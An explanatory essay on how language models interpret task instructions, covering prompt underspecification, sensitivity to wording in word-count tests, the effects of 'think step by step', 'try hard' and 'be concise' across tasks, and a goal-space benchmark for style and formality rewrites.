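# How task instructions change meaning from task to task, and what this does to the steering of language models

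## What an instruction tells a model, and what it leaves open

Most people control a large language model by writing to it in ordinary language, and what they mean often depends on the text they send with the instruction. A lawyer who attaches a twelve-page contract and writes "shorten this" wants fewer words but the same obligations, so cutting the clause on late payment would be an error. Someone who sends the same instruction with a text message to a friend wants the gist, so the model can cut a repeated apology. The instruction alone doesn't determine which kind of shortening the model should do.

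A *directive* is a plain-language instruction that tells a model what to do or how to do it. Directives leave a lot out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) underspecified when it omits requirements that matter, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their example is a prompt for a travel adviser that describes the task and the tone but doesn't mention visas. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather.

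The guesses could also change when a model was updated. One update of GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to write skimmable answers when the prompt had not asked for them. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance could drop by 19% as the list grew. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but guessing what the user left out is a different problem because the right guess differs from user to user.

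In text classification, a *label name* is the word a model must output for a class, such as PROTEST or toxic. A *label definition* is the text stating what counts as that class in a given project, and a *taxonomy* is a set of labels with their definitions and boundaries. A label's definition can differ from the ordinary meaning of its name, because the name was an ordinary word before the project adopted it. The *prior concept* is the meaning of a word such as "protest" or "toxic" that the model learned in training, before it read the user's definition.

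Three kinds of variation are easy to confuse. The same words can mean different actions in different tasks, as with "Shorten this". A label name can also stand for different classes in different datasets. For example, two projects might both have a PROTEST label, but only one might apply it to strikes. The action is the same in both projects (pick a label), but the class covers different cases. In *prompt sensitivity*, the user's meaning stays fixed, but different wordings of one request give different results.

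The difference determines what counts as a failure. A model fails if it treats the contract and the text message alike, or if it applies the same definition of "protest" to two projects that define it differently. With prompt sensitivity, the failure is the change in behaviour.

Prompts can also act on different parts of a task. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats prompts as conditions that shape how a fixed model interprets its input. It reports three experiments, in which prompts changed, respectively, judgements about how two sentences relate, the use of evidence in checking claims, and how answers fitted with their support. Most of these changes would not show up in a single accuracy score.

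### One request in several wordings

Word counts test prompt sensitivity cleanly because a script can check whether an answer has eight words. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models 100 short factual or explanatory tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and changed only the sentence that stated the length. Each model answered every version three times. The main results cover eleven models. They exclude two Gemini models that returned about three words almost regardless of the target, because the researchers could not rule out a fault in their data-collection software.

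| Wording | Answers with exactly N words |
| --- | --- |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

In a second run, "Use no word count except N" did even worse, scoring 18.7% compared with 49.2% for the plain wording. Each failure looks trivial on its own. When asked for five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet" under the plain wording, but added "here" to the end under the last wording in the table.

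Negation does not always lower compliance, since "Do not fail to" did as well as the plain request. Zhan and colleagues also tried an affirmative sentence with the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N"). Across nine models, it cut compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, nearly as low as the 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Position and length evidently matter as well as polarity, but the design did not vary each separately, so how much each contributes is not yet known.

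The averages don't show how much models differ. With that same "avoid" wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%. But Opus dropped from first place to fifth with "Use no word count except N", and 24.1% of the pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings swapped places. If someone chooses a model based on one template, the choice therefore depends partly on that template's wording.

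All five people who judged the wordings agreed that both the plain one and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, but the models complied with the second 12.2 points less often. Five annotators is a small panel, though the question was not hard. A larger reservation is that GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would do if it could count before answering.

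"Avoid" wording doesn't always do harm, either. When Zhan and colleagues asked six models for strictly valid JSON (a structured data format), the "avoid" wording scored highest, at 20.6% against 13.1% for the plain wording. Almost all of that rise came from GPT-4o mini, which went from 7% to 55%, and four of the six models hardly ever passed under any wording. This is weak evidence that "avoid" wording helps with JSON, but it is enough to reject a general rule against using it.

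Researchers dispute how common such effects are. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings of gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompt formats with the same meaning. It also cites evidence that instruction tuning (further training on instructions paired with good responses) raises average scores but leaves much of this sensitivity in place. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from rigid scoring rules, which miss correct answers that come in an unexpected form. Some prompts produce more of those answers than others. When a language model judged the answers instead, the correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

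That objection hardly applies to a word count, where a rigid rule is the right rule. But wording does not always matter. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had a model rewrite 285 prompts about whether to attend first to a living subject or to an object, kept the 262 rewrites that passed a check of meaning, and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. A choice between two options is a much broader target than an exact length. In the word-count audit, too, the gap between the plain and the "avoid" wording shrank to 8.8 points when any length from 8 to 12 words was accepted. I would guess that narrow targets reveal effects of wording that broad ones hide, though no experiment here tested this directly.

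### Several readings at once

One way to picture what happens between the words and the output is as a contest between readings. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use Bayes' rule for this. Write c for a reading and x for the prompt:

p(c | x) ∝ p(c) × p(x | c)

The weight of a reading c after the prompt x is proportional to its weight before the prompt, p(c), times the probability of the prompt under that reading, p(x | c).

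Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gives a model a contract and says "shorten this", and the model starts with a weight of 0.9 on "summarise the main points" and 0.1 on "cut words but keep every obligation". The user then adds "it must stay binding", which fits the second reading four times as well as the first (0.8 against 0.2). Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the summary and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the careful edit, or 69% and 31% when rescaled to add up to 100%. The summary keeps the larger weight despite the clear hint. A second, independent hint of the same strength would give the careful edit the larger weight, with 64% against 36%.

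A prior concept corresponds to the 0.9. A two-line definition of "toxic" has to outweigh everything the model learned about that word in training, and it will fail to do so if it fits the user's sense only somewhat better than the familiar definition does. The formula describes behaviour and does not show that a model actually calculates this sum. Bigelow and colleagues tested it by varying the number of worked examples in the prompt and by intervening on the model's internal activations, so applying it to the wording of an instruction goes beyond what they tested.

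A meaning stated in an instruction can override a word's usual meaning, at least for a while. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". They then had it complete sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

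Goworek and Dubossarsky then added one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", without comment, and the preference flipped back to "mouse". Without the redefinition, such sentences hardly changed the model's preference. This is consistent with the formula. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten raises the probability of a reading from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, which is hard to notice, but it shifts even odds to 10 to 1. However, they did not fit such a formula, and they tested only one mid-sized model, so the evidence is limited.

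People also reinterpret instructions in light of later remarks. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's example, a listener who hears "Put the kettle on" and then a question about orange juice will reconsider what the speaker wants. The same flexibility could be a nuisance for someone labelling documents, since the documents are full of the label word in its everyday sense.

### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

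*Steerability* is how reliably a user can get the output they want from a model. Some researchers define the term more broadly. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) includes playing a persona and adopting a community's norms. It uses worked examples or further training to steer models, so its scores are not comparable with those from tests of plain requests.

A user may get a disappointing output because the model can't produce a better one, or because the user can't get it to. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes. It scores every possible output by how much the user would value it. The shortfall between the best conceivable output and the one the user gets is the sum of two gaps. The *producibility gap* is the best conceivable score minus the best the model can produce, and the *steerability gap* is the best the model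 can produce minus what the user gets. Both matter, because a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable but nearly useless.

To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues sampled an output from a model and asked people to make the same model produce it again, so every target was one the model could produce. For language models, the targets were 118 news headlines rewritten by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants saw the original headline and the target, and had five attempts to instruct the model to turn the original into the target. To prevent them from dictating the target, they were not allowed to use words that appeared only in it.

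Separate raters were very satisfied with the results only about 17% of the time. They judged the last attempt closer to the target than the first in 47% of comparisons, no better than chance. One target began "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon". The participant asked the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice, apparently to hint at the forbidden word "Sopranos", and the model offered "High Notes of Heredity".

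That ban makes the test harder than ordinary use, where a user who wants the word "Sopranos" can type it. The headline result also does not separate failures caused by poor descriptions from failures caused by models following good descriptions poorly. A larger study of ten image models in the same paper partly separates the two. Raters found 60% of the reproductions unsatisfactory, and for 54% of first attempts they judged that the participant's prompt described the target better than it described the image the model made from it. In those cases the description was reasonable and the model did not follow it.

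Prompting works much better when users can name what they want. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations to push its output towards a trait or task. The paper sets goals at three levels of detail: what to express (autonomy, say), how to express it (through self-directed choice), and which exact words to include ("self-authored"). Outputs are scored out of 4 on a combination of meeting the goal, fluency and relevance to the question. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting stayed around 3.0 at all three levels, while the best steering-vector method fell from 2.94 to 1.72 as the goals became more exact. The models were small and another language model did the scoring, but the contrast with the headline test suggests that prompting works well when the goal has a name that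 means the same thing to user and model.

The cases below fall into three groups, according to where that shared understanding can fail. The first covers the use of the same directive in several tasks, with examples from "think step by step" to requests for a formal tone, and how models represent the task they are given. The second covers how label names such as "protest", "toxic" and the categories of safety classifiers are used in different datasets and taxonomies. The third covers instructions that fit more than one task or principle, and instructions and labels that are deliberately wrong.

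## "Think step by step", "try hard" and "be concise" in different tasks

The best-known instruction for language models is to reason before answering. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its *chain of thought*. In early 2022, researchers usually got a model to write one by putting worked examples in the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that one sentence could have much of the same effect. They put "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model continue, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. This is called *zero-shot* prompting because the prompt contains no worked examples.

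The sentence stayed the same across 12 datasets. The table gives some of the results for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

| Task | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step arithmetic (MultiArith) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
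| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| Working out dates | 49.3% | 67.5% |
| Simple arithmetic (AddSub) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

"Think step by step" helped most where the answer depended on several small operations in a row. The score fell slightly on AddSub, whose problems don't need multi-step calculation. It also fell on CommonsenseQA, though not always because the model reasoned badly. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that the room would be in a house, so it chose "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had picked without the phrase.

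Two of the largest gains depended partly on how Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer. The phrase raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4% on a coin-flip task, and from 12.7% to 54.8% on StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps. Both tasks have yes-or-no answers, so scores near 12% are far below chance, which suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. With a plainer final prompt ("The answer is"), accuracy without the phrase was 53.8% on coin flips and 54.3% on StrategyQA. Adding the phrase then raised coin-flip accuracy by 34 points but lowered StrategyQA accuracy by two.

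The meaning of the added sentence also mattered. On MultiArith, the model's accuracy was between 45.7% and 78.7% with nine sentences that encouraged reasoning. It was 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", close to the 17.7% with no added sentence. So extra text alone does not explain the gain. The "step by step" phrase also did little for smaller models, which suggests that it relies on an ability the model already has.

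### Where writing out the steps helps

Later researchers applied chain of thought to almost every kind of task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether that was justified. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, models averaged 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

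Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. Scores rose by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder maths problems, but changed little or not at all on questions about commonsense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

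Sprague and colleagues explain this by splitting a problem into planning and execution. In one of their examples, Courtney counted 48 people, which overstated the true number by 20%. The plan is to write the equation "the true number times 1.2 equals 48", and the execution is to divide 48 by 1.2 to get 40. To see which part chain of thought improves, they had models write the plan as a short computer program, or as logical formulas for logic problems. The models then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, ordinary software ran the plan.

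Most of the gain came from working through the plan step by step rather than from having one, and in most settings the software did this better than the models. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by letting a model keep track of intermediate results. A question such as where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup has none to track.

The boundary has exceptions on both sides. Scores improved significantly on StrategyQA for 10 of the 14 models, and on MuSR, a set of puzzles that includes murder mysteries with a hidden logical structure, for six. Some tasks with formal rules don't benefit. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found no overall gain from chain of thought on tests of abstract reasoning, and all three models did worse on a multiple-choice version of the RAVEN pattern puzzles. The difficulty there may be finding the rule, and writing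 out steps is less useful when it is unclear which steps to take.

### Following the phrase and benefiting from it

A directive can fail because the model doesn't do what it asks, because the model would have done it anyway, or because doing it doesn't help. A simple formula keeps these apart:

effect of the phrase = (r₁ − r₀) × b

Here r₁ is the share of answers in which the model reasons first when the prompt includes the phrase, r₀ is the share without it, and b is the average gain from reasoning first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasoning adds 40 points. A model that reasons in 5% of its answers unprompted and in 95% with the phrase gains 36 points from it. A model that goes from 95% to 98% gains 1.2 points. Reasoning is equally valuable to both models, but the second hardly needs to be told. (The formula assumes that reasoning helps all answers equally, which is a simplification.)

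Sprague and colleagues measured something close to b. Their direct-answer prompts told models to answer immediately, and they checked that the answers came early in the output. This was necessary because, as they point out, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out their reasoning by default on reasoning problems. Adding "think step by step" to an ordinary question may therefore yield much less than the 12-point gain in the maths comparison.

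*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) shows the other two kinds of failure in one experiment, which compared GPT-4's numerical judgements about human-robot interactions with people's judgements. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4 only sometimes reasoned first. At other times it gave no reasoning, or gave the score before the reasons. A firmer instruction to give reasons before the score made GPT-4 do so, but its agreement with people was still 0.15 lower than without any such prompt.

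### Models that already reason before answering

Many recent models write a long chain of thought before their visible answer without being asked. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied what such models gain from their training. They built hybrids in which a base model wrote the text and steering vectors pushed it towards particular kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. Signals from the base model's reasoning-trained version determined when to apply each push.

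On three sets of maths problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and its trained version when the training used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. They closed only 11% when the trained version had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. With the reinforcement-learning models, the steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time). Reinforcement learning had apparently taught those models mostly when to use steps the base model could already take.

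Venhoff and colleagues did not test "Let's think step by step", but their result fits the phrase's history. In 2022 it cued a capable model to write out steps. For a model that has learned to recognise when to do this, r₀ is already high and the reminder is less useful.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step of a written response, how likely the model was to end at a correct answer. With a separate thinking phase switched on, 61% of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, up from 24% without it. Almost all of the increase came from responses that would otherwise never have become likely to end correctly. The model had effectively solved many more problems before it began the visible response, so asking it to set out the steps there would come too late to make much difference.

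More reasoning can also make answers worse on some tasks. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading was often wrong. It hurt on some trick questions about physics and about the scope of a phrase, because the model's first answer was sometimes right and it abandoned that answer after more thought. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was correlated with failure on questions about what other people believe or intend. The length itself probably causes some of the failures, since limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, though hard questions could also contribute to the correlation by causing both long reasoning and mistakes.

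For a model that works with tools, extra thinking can replace an action. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that used a code tool to do a calculation correctly without extra thinking, but got it wrong when it tried to work it out in its reasoning. In another case, the model concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens.

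All of these studies changed a model's thinking mode or its length limit, so they are good evidence about whether more reasoning helps, but only indirect evidence about what typing the phrase does.

### A general phrase and a specific cue in Minecraft

Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *MineCEraft*, where they had language models build structures in the game Minecraft. One measure was path efficiency, the shortest possible path between block placements divided by the path the model took, so placing every block next to the previous one scores 100%.

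On a foundation-building task, Lee and colleagues compared the plain instruction with two longer versions. One added "Let's think step by step." The other also told the model to consider what order to place the blocks in to "optimize the movement path".

| Model | Plain instruction | Step by step | Order of blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 79.2% |
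| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 58.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |

The repeated 58.3% probably comes from a simple loop that, as Lee and colleagues observed, models often use. The loop lays one row from left to right, returns to the left edge and starts the next. For a square of six blocks by six, that path is 60 units long, while a path that reverses direction at the end of each row is 35 units, or 58.3% as long. The 79.2% is halfway between 58.3% and 100%, as it would be if Claude and GPT-5 mini had used the shorter path half the time. If so, the general phrase didn't change the models' usual procedure, while the specific cue sometimes led them to use the shorter path.

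This suggests that "think step by step" works only when a model has a suitable procedure and would not otherwise write it out. In the Minecraft task, three of the models probably already had a procedure, but it was a row-by-row loop, which was wrong for a short path. Thinking it through step by step would not replace it with a better one.

This comparison covers only one task, and there are two other reasons to be careful with it. First, the specific cue told the models what to optimise. The gain may come from stating a goal that the standard prompt left out, short travel distance, rather than from asking for a particular kind of thought. A version that said only "keep the movement path short" would help to separate the two. Second, the standard prompt also told the models to "Be very brief in your responses" and to start building immediately. Both instructions work against "think step by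 step", and the models may not have written out any steps.

### Asking for more effort

"Try hard" is vaguer than "think step by step" because it specifies neither a procedure nor a feature of the text, such as a formal tone, but it can still change the output. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and Chinese-to-English translations. Every prompt described a competition in which the best entry would earn funding for a children's hospital. Half of the prompts also included an exhortation about the competition's importance and the need to do well. Three other language models compared the outputs without being told which ones came from prompts with the exhortation.

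| Task | Wins for the exhortation, ties excluded | Models with a clear gain | Extra words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay | 84.0% | 7 of 7 | 17 |
| Grant abstract | 80.6% | 7 of 7 | 14 |
| Incident report | 80.7% | 7 of 7 | 66 |
| Translation | 61.8% | 4 of 7 | no notable change |

Telling the models to try hard produced a clear gain in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The effect was much smaller on translation, perhaps because the Chinese text already determines most of the content. A translator would be making a mistake by adding an argument or an example, as an essay writer can. The translations improved by becoming more fluent in English and more clearly structured.

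The 84% win rate leaves out ties, so the share of all pairs that favoured the exhortation may be lower. In a related comparison in the same paper, more than half of the pairs were ties. The win rate also does not measure how much better the essays were.

Another problem is that the judges tended to prefer longer texts with rarer words, and the exhortation produced both. After adjustment for length, the exhortation still raised ratings for depth of argument in essays and for concreteness of planned actions in incident reports, so it did not just add padding. But a language model made those ratings too, and human readers might value the changes differently. The wording of the exhortation also varied somewhat with the task, so the tasks shared a request for effort rather than one fixed sentence.

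Other appeals to the importance of the work had no measurable effect. In a separate experiment, Zhou and Ackerman measured which outcomes each model preferred, such as saving more lives or passing a particular policy, then promised a preferred or less preferred outcome if the model's entry won. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. By contrast, entries prompted with "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) beat those prompted with "You are a skilled essayist" 61.2% of the time across the four tasks. Models apparently respond more to a direct request for good work, or a description of someone who produces it, than to a good reason for doing it.

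The effort test measured quality as judges saw it, so it doesn't show that "try hard" makes a model more likely to get a calculation right. The models also ran without their reasoning modes. On a maths problem, "try hard" would help only if it led the model to do something useful that it wouldn't otherwise do, such as checking its work.

### Asking for less

When a model is told to "be concise" in an email, it cuts words that the reader doesn't need. In a calculation, the same instruction may make it cut the working it needs to reach the answer, at least when it has no separate place to reason.

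The comparisons by Sprague and colleagues show how much accuracy is lost in the extreme case where the model writes no working at all. On symbolic, maths and logic tasks, average performance was 45.5 without chain of thought and 56.9 with it. On other tasks the difference was less than a point, so skipping the reasoning there saves time and money with almost no loss of accuracy.

Language models don't need to write out their reasoning to solve some problems that seem to require reflection. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave ChatGPT models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and told them to reply as briefly as possible, without explanation. Written reasoning helped the models avoid the tempting answers, but they solved a large majority of the puzzles without it.

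Brevity seems to have done more harm in Minecraft. When Lee and colleagues removed "Be very brief in your responses" from the standard prompt, all four models they tested improved by 20 to 40 points at building in a valid order, with foundations before columns and walls before the roof. A plausible reason is that the models now had room to set out a plan. But some models got worse at shape, efficiency or avoiding floating blocks. The person who wrote the instruction presumably wanted an agent that didn't chatter, and may not have expected it to affect the building order.

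A request for brevity may not affect the reasoning of models with a separate thinking phase, so a short reply doesn't prove that the model thought less. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that some models keep reasoning when told to "answer directly", and may even discard a correct answer in the prompt and start thinking again.

When a request does shorten the reasoning, the effect depends on how long the reasoning was to begin with. According to the survey, accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which the best length became shorter as models became more capable. It also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more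 often, but those models were abandoning promising ideas too early, which shorter reasoning would not necessarily fix. So "be concise" may help a strong model that is overthinking an easy question and hurt a weaker one that is halfway through a hard calculation. A user who needs a firm limit on the reasoning is probably better off setting a token cap, where the system offers one, than asking for brevity.

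## Requests for style and tone in different writing tasks

A model asked to make a text more formal can also change other properties, such as its length. Suppose a job applicant submits a 250-word cover letter with this request and gets back 400 words of stiff, heavy prose. A test that scored only formality would count this as a success, but the applicant can't use the letter if the employer accepts at most 300 words.

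*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that measures several properties of a rewrite at once and is meant to cover unusual requests as well as common ones. People often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely for it to be more formal and shorter, so a model could do well on a benchmark drawn from real chats and still fail the rarer request.

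### A text as a point and a request as a target

The test places every text in a *goal-space* with one axis for each property. Chang and colleagues used four properties that a program can calculate.

| Property | What the program measures | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading difficulty | US school grade, from words per sentence and syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Balance between parts of speech | 40.4 | 69.1 |
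| Variety of vocabulary | How far a text runs before its words repeat too much | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

The formality score rests on the idea that informal language leans on context. "She did it there" makes sense only to someone who knows who, what and where, while "The manager signed the contract in Leeds" needs less help. Each part of speech enters the formula as a percentage:

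formality = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Chang and colleagues set the ends of the axes by measuring 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot summaries. The middle 95% of these texts runs from 0 to 1 on each axis, and more extreme texts are scored 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

A request defines a second point in the same space, the target. If a text has a formality of 0.2 and the user wants 0.4 more, the target has a formality of 0.6 and the same values as the source on all other axes. A template then words the request as "slightly more formal" if the change is below 0.2, "more formal" if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and "much more formal" if it is above 0.5.

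Real texts cluster in some parts of the space, so Chang and colleagues sampled 64 source texts, giving more weight to those from sparse regions. For each text, they generated 32 targets by choosing three of the four properties at random and moving each up or down by 0.1 to 0.7, within the limits of its axis. The resulting 2,048 requests covered common and rare combinations much more evenly than real chats do.

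Three formulas score the result. Write s for the source, t for the target and r for the rewrite, with double bars for the length of a line in the space:

steering error = ‖t − r‖

miscalibration = ‖part of (t − r) along the line from s to t‖ / ‖t − s‖

orthogonality = ‖part of (t − r) at right angles to that line‖ / ‖r − s‖

*Steering error* is the distance between the rewrite and the target. *Miscalibration* is the error in the requested direction, as a share of the requested change, so leaving the text unchanged gives a miscalibration of exactly 1. *Orthogonality* measures side effects as the share of the actual movement that was at right angles to the request, where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

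This example uses invented numbers and only two properties. The user wants to make a text more formal without changing its length.

| | Formality | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 0.20 | 0.10 (221 words) |
| Target | 0.60 | 0.10 (221 words) |
| Rewrite | 0.80 | 0.35 (579 words) |

The rewrite overshoots by 0.20 on formality and by 0.25 on length, so the steering error is √(0.20² + 0.25²) = 0.32. The user requested a change of 0.40, so the miscalibration is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. The text moved by √(0.60² + 0.25²) = 0.65 in total, so the orthogonality is 0.25 / 0.65 = 0.38.

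The actual scoring is slightly more lenient. Chang and colleagues first sorted the requested and actual changes into the ranges covered by the phrases in the instructions. If the target was an increase of 0.3 and the model produced an increase of 0.4, they counted no error, because "more formal" covers both.

### Formality and reading difficulty move together

Chang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The newest models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores may not hold for current systems. GPT-4.1 had a median steering error of 0.429 and Llama 3.3-70B had 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guesses at the target. Larger models were better at judging how far to go, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality hardly improved with size, and the best median was 0.718.

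The main score of 0.718 mixes side effects with requests that the model only partly carried out, so it doesn't mean that 72% of the change fell on properties the user hadn't mentioned. Each request named three properties, and if a model changes them in the wrong proportions, some of its movement is also at right angles to the request. Suppose a user asks for 0.3 more formality and 0.3 more length, and the model makes the text exactly 0.3 more formal but doesn't change its length. The model has changed only a property the user mentioned, but its orthogonality is still 0.71.

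When requests named reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3-70B tended to make texts more formal as it made them harder to read. Its steering error was also higher when a request went against this tendency. The median error was 0.404 when the request called for reading difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when it called for them to move in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

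One rewrite by Llama 3.1-8B shows how this happens. The model was asked to make a rambling Reddit post about a goodbye party more formal but easier to read. It wrote that the "incident transpired last night, subsequent to the stroke of midnight". It also replaced many pronouns with nouns, which raised the formality score as requested. But the average word grew from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which by itself adds about seven school grades to the reading difficulty.

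Formal writing often uses longer words, so the model may have learned to associate the two. A user who wants a formal letter that everyone can read, such as a notice to tenants, needs the formality without the longer words.

### Better prompts, more attempts and further training

Chang and colleagues then tried three ways to improve the rewrites, starting with the prompt. Their default prompt included the line "You MUST not change anything else about the other parts of the text". When they removed that line and added concrete suggestions, such as using fewer contractions, Llama 3.1-8B's median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Perhaps the ban on other changes had also kept the model from making the change the user wanted.

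Side effects stayed severe with every prompt, including one that told the model to propose its edits before making them. The sentence banning other changes reduced them somewhat when the rest of the request was plain, but it probably hurt calibration, and no wording solved both problems.

*Best-of-N sampling* means generating N rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model in the test achieved with a single attempt, and an orthogonality of 0.673. Chang and colleagues went up to 128 attempts, but each doubling of N beyond four lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

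This fits the distinction that Vafa and colleagues drew between what a model can produce and what a user can get it to produce. The small model could produce better rewrites, but a user who asked once was unlikely to get one. Best-of-N is also harder to use in practice than in the test. The test program could pick the best candidate because it had the target's exact coordinates, but someone with a cover letter doesn't have these and would have to read the candidates.

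The third method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded Llama 3.1-8B for low steering error. For simplicity, Chang and colleagues used only two axes, reading difficulty and formality, and each training request named one of them. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests about texts that weren't in the training set.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
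| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one attempt | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

After training, a single attempt by the model had lower steering error than the best of 128 attempts before training, almost entirely because the model got much better at judging how large a change to make. Side effects did not improve, but that comparison unfairly favored the untrained model. It copied out the source text in 13.2% of cases, which produces no side effects but doesn't do what the user asked. The trained model stopped copying.

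The reward also had to cover both kinds of error. When Chang and colleagues rewarded only low orthogonality, orthogonality fell to 0.025 but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than leaving every text unchanged.

Chang and colleagues also tested the model on requests that named both properties, a kind of request not included in its training. Before training, average orthogonality was 0.216 when the two changes went in the same direction and 0.330 when they went in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues interpret the closing of this gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the properties more independently. But the gap closed mostly because side effects got worse on the easier, same-direction requests, so these averages only weakly support that claim.

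The trained model's version of the Reddit post is a better argument for it. The model still used more nouns and longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, so the text became more formal without becoming harder to read. This is one example, and Chang and colleagues chose it because it showed a large improvement.

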